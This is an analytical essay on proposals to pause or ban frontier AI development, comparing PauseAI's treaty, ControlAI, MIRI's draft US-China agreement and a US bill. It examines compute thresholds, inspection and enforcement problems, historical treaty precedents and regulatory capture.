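Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. He now chairs the board, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for support, da Rui and Fournes wrote that the group had spent under $600,000 in total over three years, had organised supporters in more than 15 countries, and had held the largest AI safety protest yet, with 300 people in London. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach, though in 2024 it referred its readers to PauseAI's proposal.

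PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that a company can make a lot of money, and a country can gain a lot of power, by developing a new AI before its rivals. PauseAI therefore expects no company or country to pause on its own. The pursuit of power would explain why even a state laboratory without shareholders might race, but PauseAI offers little evidence of how strong that motive is.

Da Rui and Fournes add that developers and governments stay in the race for different reasons. Some have not heard of the danger. Some think the race is inevitable and fear that the outcome would be worse if they dropped out. Others are reckless and will gamble with everyone's lives for a chance of winning. Those who think the race is inevitable might need only an assurance that their rivals will stop too, which is the condition Hassabis and Amodei have both set for stopping. An assurance would not stop the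 reckless ones, so PauseAI wants a treaty that binds developers whether or not they consent.

PauseAI mostly leaves drafting laws to other groups and tries to make passing them politically rewarding. Da Rui and Fournes write that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans favour a pause. That support must be shallow if, as da Rui and Fournes also write, politicians face no body of voters who care about the risk of extinction. The group has had little success with legislation so far, and Longterm Wiki lists no documented policy wins.

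### The treaty and its agency

PauseAI has revised its proposal several times. In the version dated 9 October, PauseAI (2024) expected world leaders to negotiate the treaty at a summit and wanted every member of the United Nations to sign it. In the version dated 4 February, PauseAI (2025) complained that three summits had produced nothing legally binding and asked instead for a new, faster way of making treaties. The United States and China would have to take part, all countries would have to support the process, and no single country could veto it.

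Those requirements are hard to combine, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. If one country refused, the others could usually go ahead without it. But if that country were the United States or China, some of the leading developers would remain free to continue, so each has a veto in practice. Da Rui and Fournes hope to overcome that veto through pressure, since holding out should become harder as more countries adopt controls.

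PauseAI's proposed treaty would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would approve large training runs and model deployments, and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. Its approval powers would make it more powerful than the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that governments do not divert material to weapons but leaves reactor licensing to national regulators.

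Developers would need an international agency's approval to train any model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted as a model is trained. A university group could therefore need the agency's permission to train a model smaller than GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters.

Much stricter rules would apply to general AI systems above a higher threshold, roughly the level of GPT-4. Developers could train these systems only if their safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, such as those used to look for cancer in medical images. Its proposals for verifying compliance include tracking chips, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers.

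Nobody can currently give such a guarantee. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, quotes the British government's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. PauseAI also warns against relying entirely on tests. Its condition would therefore amount to a ban until the science improves, which PauseAI accepts may never happen. In 2025 it began to call the pause "temporary", but kept a passage saying that if the alignment problem has no solution, nobody should ever train such systems.

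Even after a model passed this hurdle, developers could release it only if independent testers had found no dangerous capabilities. Read strictly, this rule could keep a model off the market for being good at finding security holes in software, a skill that people who defend computer systems also need. PauseAI would leave the list of dangerous capabilities open so that more could be added as AI improves.

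PauseAI also proposes that governments ban training on copyrighted material and hold developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems. Governments could adopt both measures without an agency. PauseAI recommends them partly because they would slow development.

### Thresholds that existing models have passed

Under the 2025 text, the strictest rules cover a general AI model that meets any one of these tests:

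- It has more than 10^12 parameters, or one trillion.
- Its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.
- Its developer expects it to score more than 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

PauseAI's 2024 standard covered any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The exam score that replaced it is easier to check and keeps the standard at about the same level, since GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

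That level is now far behind the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-4 itself would break the limit. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. Several companies' models had already scored above 86% on the exam in 2024.

Adopting these numbers today would therefore stop companies from training even new models much weaker than the ones they already sell. In the 2025 text, PauseAI does not say what should happen to the existing models. A government would have to either withdraw products that millions of people use or let today's leading companies go on selling models that no newcomer could lawfully match.

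A fixed limit on operations also loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If they need only a third as much computation each year as the year before, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, well below the limit, with no loss of capability. The model could still be covered because of its exam score, but the developer would have to predict that score before training began. PauseAI acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict, as Scholefield and colleagues note.

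Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare have lower limits, from 10^21 to 10^24 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, but it only imposes extra duties on developers whose models exceed that number. A low limit covers many harmless models, while a high one may miss an efficient and dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues report that drafters usually plan to revise the number regularly.

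### Who would control a safe superintelligence

PauseAI would keep some restrictions even if researchers solved the safety problem, because it holds that a superintelligence "is too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". This is the closest it comes to addressing ownership. The principle counts as much against control by a national laboratory that Congress owned and supervised as against control by OpenAI.

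In 2025 PauseAI asked for "strong democratic control" without explaining how it would work. By April 2026, it had proposed letting a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of any superhuman AI (PauseAI, 2026). These countries could block even a safe AI if they objected to the instructions its operators gave it or the values its developers instilled in it.

This would give people abroad some protection from a decision that affected them, which a national laboratory would not. But that protection would come only through their governments, many of which are not democratic. The rules also make it easier to stop than to start again, because no single country could block the pause, but a group of countries could block a launch after it.

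### Limits on algorithms and chips

Training a dangerous system currently takes so many chips that inspectors might be able to find them. PauseAI expects this to change as hardware and algorithms improve, until someone could train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore wants governments to consider restricting the publication of new training methods and of techniques that make finished models run better. It also wants them to consider limiting progress in hardware, including chip design, the machines that print circuits on chips, and quantum computers.

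PauseAI used to compare the limits on publication with bans on illegal pornography. By April 2026 it was pointing to biosecurity, where it thinks governments have restricted dangerous research quite effectively. Both comparisons share a weakness, since an efficient training method is useful for nearly every kind of AI, including the narrow systems that PauseAI wants to exempt. In the United States, a ban on publishing mathematics would also face a constitutional challenge on free-speech grounds.

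The limits on hardware respond to an objection from Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* reproduces her calculation that if the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it will be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train far more powerful models. PauseAI thinks there are strong arguments that this is unlikely, but it would still pause the relevant hardware research. That makes its demand much larger, because better chips are also used in phones, weather forecasting and medical research, and a longer pause would have to cover more of the computer industry.

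### Why ask one country to act first?

PauseAI opens its proposal by asking individual countries to pause "right now", although it expects none to do so alone. It particularly wants the United States to act, or failing that California, because almost all the leading AI companies are there. PauseAI US (2024) gives the same reason for campaigning in America.

The two positions fit together if the national pause is short. PauseAI says countries will not give up their competitive advantage "for a long time" unless others do the same. A federal statute would stop all American developers at once and show China that the United States was serious about a treaty. But Chinese developers are close enough behind that an American government could not wait long for China's answer. A California law would be a weaker option, because companies might move their work to another state.

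PauseAI, however, wants countries to adopt immediately the same measure it wants in the treaty, not a short national pause. The measure would last until developers could build the systems safely and under democratic control. A government that adopted it as written would be taking the risk that PauseAI expects every government to refuse. Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is "no long-term answer". An expiry date, or a condition that China follow suit, would remove the inconsistency.

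PauseAI's theory of change describes another way for one country to act, which better fits the group's account of competition. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, developers everywhere would have trouble getting new chips. The Dutch would lose a lot of money, but they have no frontier laboratory that could fall behind. In December 2025, PauseAI protested in Amsterdam to urge ASML and the Dutch government to cut off companies developing superintelligence.

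PauseAI goes too far in claiming that the entire industry would pause if one of these suppliers did. A cut-off would be more likely to slow AI development than to stop it, because developers could keep training on the chips they already have and China would have even more reason to build its own.

### The march between two embassies

The French group Pause IA called on supporters to march in Paris on 14 November 2026 from the American embassy to the Chinese one, according to Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the following week at a summit in Shenzhen, and the organisers explained in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* that they wanted the two presidents to agree to end the AI arms race. They planned to finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted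 the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Allied groups called marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026). They also wanted a treaty between the United States and China. One protester, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, said that if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if the United States alone slowed down, China would.

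PauseAI was already making demands of governments in May 2023, when it protested at Google DeepMind to call for an international summit. It still tries to influence companies directly too, and has since held another protest at Google DeepMind over safety promises that it accuses the company of breaking.

The presidents did not agree to the treaty. Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026) reported on 19 November that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi wanted to cooperate on safety. This was a setback for the advocates' whole approach, which relies on governments to agree where companies cannot. Xi's position suggests that China's refusal was not the immediate obstacle, though cooperating on safety could mean much less than a ban.

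### What other campaigners and legislators propose

Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs politicians and drafts policy. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning. This demand is narrower than PauseAI's, because most models more powerful than GPT-4 are not superintelligent. Several governments have set up national AI safety institutes to study advanced models. ControlAI wants these institutes to become independent regulators with authority over models above certain limits on computation and general intelligence.

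Miotti's earlier plans were stricter. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of computation. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the cap was 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of PauseAI's limit. In a companion paper, Miotti and Wasil reserved training above 10^24 operations for a single laboratory run jointly by many countries, much as the Baruch Plan would have handled atomic energy. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Miotti and three colleagues asked governments to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

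The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, would let development continue until there was evidence of unacceptable danger. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers above a compute threshold would have to let auditors examine their models, security and management. The member countries' safety institutes would form a network with the authority to pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable, according to the group's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", promises to take particular precautions if a model is found to have a particular dangerous ability.

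US Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September 2026, nine days before Amodei's essay. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and could review models. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

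Sanders and Casar define superintelligence broadly enough to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already qualify, in which case the permanent ban would cover them and the agency would have to supervise their destruction. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to what safety advocates fear.

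Several employees of AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, endorsed Senator Sanders's bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A British bill would also ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British ban could directly affect a frontier developer, though Google could move the work abroad.

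| Proposal | What it would ban | What triggers the ban | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training general AI above roughly the level of GPT-4 | The treaty or national law takes effect | An international agency | When developers can guarantee safety and countries accept the controls, or never |
| ControlAI | Developing superintelligence | The prohibition takes effect | Independent national regulators | After 20 years in Miotti's 2024 plan |
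| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development that poses unacceptable risks | A judgement by safety institutes | An international network of the institutes | Presumably when the institutes judge the risks acceptable |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | The law takes effect | A new US federal agency | The pause ends when rules and reviews are ready, but the ban on superintelligence is permanent |

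The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also drafted an agreement under which states would gather large clusters of AI chips in places they could monitor (MIRI's *Summary*).

These proposals differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. PauseAI would make developers show that a system is safe before they train it, and Miotti and Wasil likewise want "affirmative evidence of safety". Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers may continue until the institutes find that the danger is too great. Scholefield and colleagues, citing a researcher named Righetti, describe a problem with relying on such findings. If a model cannot do something dangerous in a test, it is probably safe in that respect. But a model that can answer hard questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon, so institutes may struggle to convince a government to order a pause.

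Righetti suggests designing tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such trials take time, and a model might improve considerably before the results arrived. PauseAI's proposal to stop development first would avoid that danger, but it would also block many systems that would have proved harmless.

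### How the designs answer the cartel charge

PauseAI's 2025 proposal does not mention cartels or antitrust law, but its treaty would impose binding rules, so companies would not need to make an agreement with each other. ControlAI's prohibition would not need one either, nor would Sanders and Casar's bill, though the bill would apply only within American jurisdiction. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty resembles the version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme in which a regulator orders the pause. Under the treaty, a network of public institutes would be the regulator.

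PauseAI sells no AI models, and the employees who endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill were supporting severe restrictions on their own employers. Critics therefore have less reason to suspect their motives than Amodei's. But PauseAI still has to raise money, and frightening predictions may help it do so.

The proposals differ most in how much competition they would suppress. Nobody yet sells superintelligence as ControlAI defines it, so under a ban customers would lose no existing product and companies could keep competing to improve ordinary models. Companies could also race up to the limit, which is dangerous if nobody knows exactly where it is. PauseAI's thresholds would leave more room for error, but they would end most competition to build better general models, and its hardware limits would restrict chipmakers too. A critic who worries mainly about lost competition should therefore object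 more to PauseAI's treaty than to a temporary pact between four companies.

Voters would have less influence over the international agency PauseAI proposes than over Congress, although a treaty could give countries without a frontier AI lab a say.

PauseAI's plan to cut off the supply of chips could leave the decision with a private company. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to stop selling its machines, the order would have public authority, but PauseAI also lobbies the suppliers themselves. ASML could stop alone without forming a cartel, but its managers would be deciding the pace of AI development for the whole world. People who object to Amodei and Altman having that power have the same reason to object to ASML having it.

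Senator Sanders is unusual in proposing both public ownership and a ban. The ban would bind the companies however the government voted its shares, even if the government wanted higher dividends. But the same wish for dividends could lead a future Congress to repeal the ban.

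## Could governments enforce such an agreement on one another?

Unlike a rival company, a government can send inspectors into an AI developer's data centre with a warrant, fine or imprison people who break its rules, and apply those rules to developers who never agreed to them. Every treaty proposal relies on these powers, but they work best inside a country's own borders. A treaty on AI would have to produce something similar between countries that do not trust each other.

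### How large a penalty has to be

In the payoff table for a pause, a developer gained 2 points by racing if its rival paused, and 1 point if its rival raced too. Suppose a government catches a racing developer with probability *p* and then takes *F* points from it. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, so pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does once

*p* × *F* > 2.

If *p* is 0.8 and *F* is 3, the expected penalty is 2.4, and the scores become:

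| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 for each | 0 for the developer, 2.6 for the rival |
| **Developer races** | 2.6 for the developer, 0 for the rival | −1.4 for each |

A harsher penalty can make up for weaker detection, but only to a point. If inspectors catch one cheat in five, the penalty must exceed 10 points, twice what a lone racer wins. The penalty also has to come in time, because a developer that already controlled a superintelligence might be beyond punishment. So *p* is the chance of catching a cheat before the cheating succeeds.

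Courts and police can punish a company for a violation, but no court has that power over the United States or China. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both countries accept its authority, and either can veto action by the UN Security Council. The other parties to a treaty would have to punish a violation themselves, and sanctions would hurt their own trade too.

The easiest way for a government to punish cheating would be to end its own pause and race as well. Companies could make the same threat to one another, and it works better the sooner each side notices that the other has cheated. Between two great powers, a treaty might therefore help mainly by speeding up detection.

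### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can develop it safely, which they think could take decades. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to consent to its decisions. A technical body would write the detailed rules, which either country could veto.

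The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must give inspectors access to their code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing before training starts.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.
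- Models that predate the treaty may receive no more than 10^23 operations of further training.

The ban's threshold is a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold. People could keep using those models, partly because developers have published many of them for anyone to download and no government could recall the copies.

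The treaty would also control chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have 120 days to move their chips to a facility that inspectors could visit. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. The threshold is based on the treaty's training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small unmonitored group could not easily break the ban.

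Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to its declared site. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

The most unusual articles restrict research. Members would ban work on better AI chips and work that makes general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also ban methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, because such a run would be harder to find. Scientists could still build specialised systems, for example to discover drugs.

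Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would think the drawbacks far outweighed the benefits.

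China would object that American companies could keep their stronger existing models while Chinese companies could not train models to match them. In October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual agreement.

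### How inspectors would look for cheating

Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could learn a lot inside a declared one by installing cameras, measuring how much power the chips draw, and rerunning some of the logged work to check that the log is accurate. They could also require slow cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for customers but not train a large new one.

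Chips that securely report their own activity would need fewer inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop. Until then, if inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Logs are easier to falsify when auditors have no other evidence to check them against. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed an audit of how AI companies divide their computing power between research and other work. They found their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6% is the work of 6,000 chips, so even the improved audit could miss a substantial project.

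Undeclared data centres are the most difficult challenge for verification, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding these sites. Governments could offer informants money, as the American securities regulator does, and asylum for their families.

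Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the services to have trouble below 100. Many experiments need far fewer. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, another of the drafters, of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A site with eight H100s would be under the treaty's 16-chip limit, so its owner would not have to declare it. A cheat would still need many more chips to find out which ideas work at full scale, since many that succeed in small tests fail in large ones.

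*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the two countries could check each other's commitments, also reports that available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. In the penalty calculation, *p* could be high for a huge training run and close to zero for a few researchers with a rack of chips.

### One suspected violation

Suppose a whistleblower tells American officials that China has hidden 5,000 H100s in an undeclared building. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, these could perform 10^24 operations in a little over two days and 10^25 in about 23 days. Under the draft, the case would go as follows:

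1. The United States notifies China and the coalition. China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States asks the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the council agrees, China has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile officials may watch the building and search anyone who leaves.
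3. If the inspectors find a violation, the council can order extra monitoring, make China give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to bombing the site. It must explain its purpose publicly and stop when the threat has ended. The other members promise not to retaliate.

China could train a model above the limit before its explanation was due. It could also stop the procedure at the second step, because it sits on the council and a challenge inspection needs the council's unanimous approval. It could block council sanctions in the same way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's stronger rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it, although no country has ever requested one.

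The United States would then have to act alone or drop the matter. It could impose its own sanctions or leave the treaty, and the draft would even allow an airstrike. But the United States could not count on China to keep a promise not to retaliate after an American airstrike on its soil. The drafters cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

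The veto may be necessary to get both countries to sign. The United States would still have information about the other country's conduct, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both powers and each would run its own intelligence effort. American officials could therefore treat a refused inspection as evidence of guilt, but to act on it they would have to rely on American power rather than the treaty's procedures. Those procedures would work better against a smaller country, which would have no veto and would face both powers at once.

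### Countries outside the agreement

Governments that control the supply of chips can do much more about a newcomer than members of a private pact can. Under the draft, members would refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to any country outside the treaty. A country that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes similar export controls, with technical help for countries that sign.

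Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, is an awkward case because China claims the island as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

By one estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining the rest of the world, another developer might reach the frontier in a couple of years. A treaty between the two would therefore be useful immediately, but other countries would need to join for it to last for decades.

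Export controls would not be enough against a country that already had chips or could make its own. The draft allows members to attack such a country if it tries to build superintelligence, but a non-member has not agreed to accept such an attack. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one. Threats would also be less likely to deter a non-member that had nuclear weapons.

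Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has not completely stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs. North Korea joined, withdrew and built them despite sanctions. The world has survived these exceptions, but advocates who think a single superintelligence could kill everyone cannot tolerate even one, which is why the draft agreement is so harsh. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, though a government determined to leave would have little reason to comply.

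### Why a compute threshold weakens

Like PauseAI's limit, the draft treaty's limit on training operations would loosen as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues assumed that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third each year. A newer estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. For a model that needs 10^25 operations today, the two rates give:

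| | Threefold gain each year | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the sixfold rate, a model that the draft treaty bans today could be trained under the 10^24 limit within two years. To keep giving the same assurance, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink just as fast, from 16 now to fewer than three after one year and less than one after two years. Enforcing it would soon mean inspecting ordinary people's computers.

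On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to models above 10^26, so a treaty with that limit would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

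The next day, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. He guessed that with current methods, a model as good as the first version of Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations. If he is right, such a model would require a hundred times the computation the draft treaty allows. That requirement would fall below the limit in about two and a half years at a sixfold annual gain, or in a little over four years at a threefold gain.

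So the disclosure makes high compute thresholds look useless and suggests that low ones would not last long without other measures, though it does not rule out thresholds entirely.

A government could lower the limit every year. Aguirre would give an international agency that power, and the draft treaty would let the head of the technical body change the limit for 30 days without waiting for the council. But each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

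Another remedy is to measure what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient method would lower the loss, so efficiency gains would not loosen this limit as they would a limit on computation. But as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach it to write code and solve scientific problems.

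Of these remedies, only Scher and colleagues' ban on research tackles the cause, because it would slow the efficiency gains themselves. It is also the hardest to reconcile with a free society. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment they are discovered. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. AI research is much more widespread than bomb design, and much more of it has peaceful uses.

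Enforcing the ban would also mean watching people closely. Scher considers monitoring software on researchers' work devices, interviews, sting operations and lie detectors, whose reliability is unproven. Inspectors might also use automated filters to check what people type into AI models for signs of forbidden research. He warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

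A rival plan, *AI 2040* by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, would instead make all AI research public while delaying superintelligence until 2040. This would avoid policing scientists and would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. But everyone, including people with hidden chips, would learn of each gain in efficiency. One LessWrong user concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that secret projects would be easier than *AI 2040* assumes, and that the delay therefore could not last as long.

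### Two earlier treaties

Governments have stopped profitable industries by treaty before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the refrigerator and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the production they set out to end. Members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, much as the draft AI treaty would restrict trade in chips, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

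The protocol also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted, and the emissions fell.

The comparison with refrigerant gases fails in important ways, though. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and no government expected to dominate its rivals by producing more of the gases. Atmospheric measurements also revealed violations, which they can't do for a secret training run. Governments could monitor chips and electricity use instead, but both become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient.

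The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, failed in the way advocates fear most. The Soviet Union helped create it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

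The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure does not show that a treaty with inspectors would fail. Governments later tried to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft system, arguing that it would endanger military and commercial secrets. Inspections under an AI treaty would expose similar secrets.

Biological weapons work was also easier to conceal than frontier AI development is now, because a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, while a data centre with 100,000 chips is difficult to miss. If the number of chips needed for dangerous AI work keeps falling, that work will become easier to hide.

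### Would a treaty only move the race to governments?

A sceptic might say that a treaty would move the race from companies to armies and intelligence services, which have the most to gain from superintelligence and the most practice at keeping secrets. The draft leaves them some room to hide such work, because its technical body could allow less intrusive inspections at data centres that are sensitive for national security. Governments that expected the treaty to collapse one day might also compete to have the most chips and the best researchers when it did.

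Advocates can reply that governments can already start secret projects in their own laboratories, and that a treaty would at least slow such projects down. Their managers could not buy chips openly or recruit from a thriving industry. They could not easily use a large declared data centre, because inspectors there would be looking for unfamiliar training methods. To stop members from preparing for a restart, the council could limit chip production to roughly the number needed to replace old chips.

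This is a good reply as long as dangerous work requires many experts and chips, but it weakens as AI systems learn to do the research themselves. Scher observes that a secret project would then need only chips, and AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that delay could undermine it.

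They also expected governments to reach such a treaty in stages. First, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on the responsible use of AI. The two countries would then share information about their largest systems and test ways of checking each other's data centres. The ban on large training runs would take effect only in the fourth stage.

In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). That agreement belongs to the first stage of the drafters' timetable.

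## Would government enforcement end the cartel problem or entrench it?

Private cartels usually break up because members cheat or newcomers enter the market. A government can punish the cheats and keep the newcomers out, so critics can object that safety advocates would be supplying the enforcement that cartels lack. If the leading AI companies shaped the law, a government-enforced slowdown could protect them from competition for decades, whereas a private agreement would soon break down.

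### Why an industry might want regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. Economists now call this regulatory capture. In Stigler's account, an industry can ask the state for money, control over who may enter the market, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Powerful industries would usually rather control entry than receive money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it.

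Airlines were one of his examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. It had not let any new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938.

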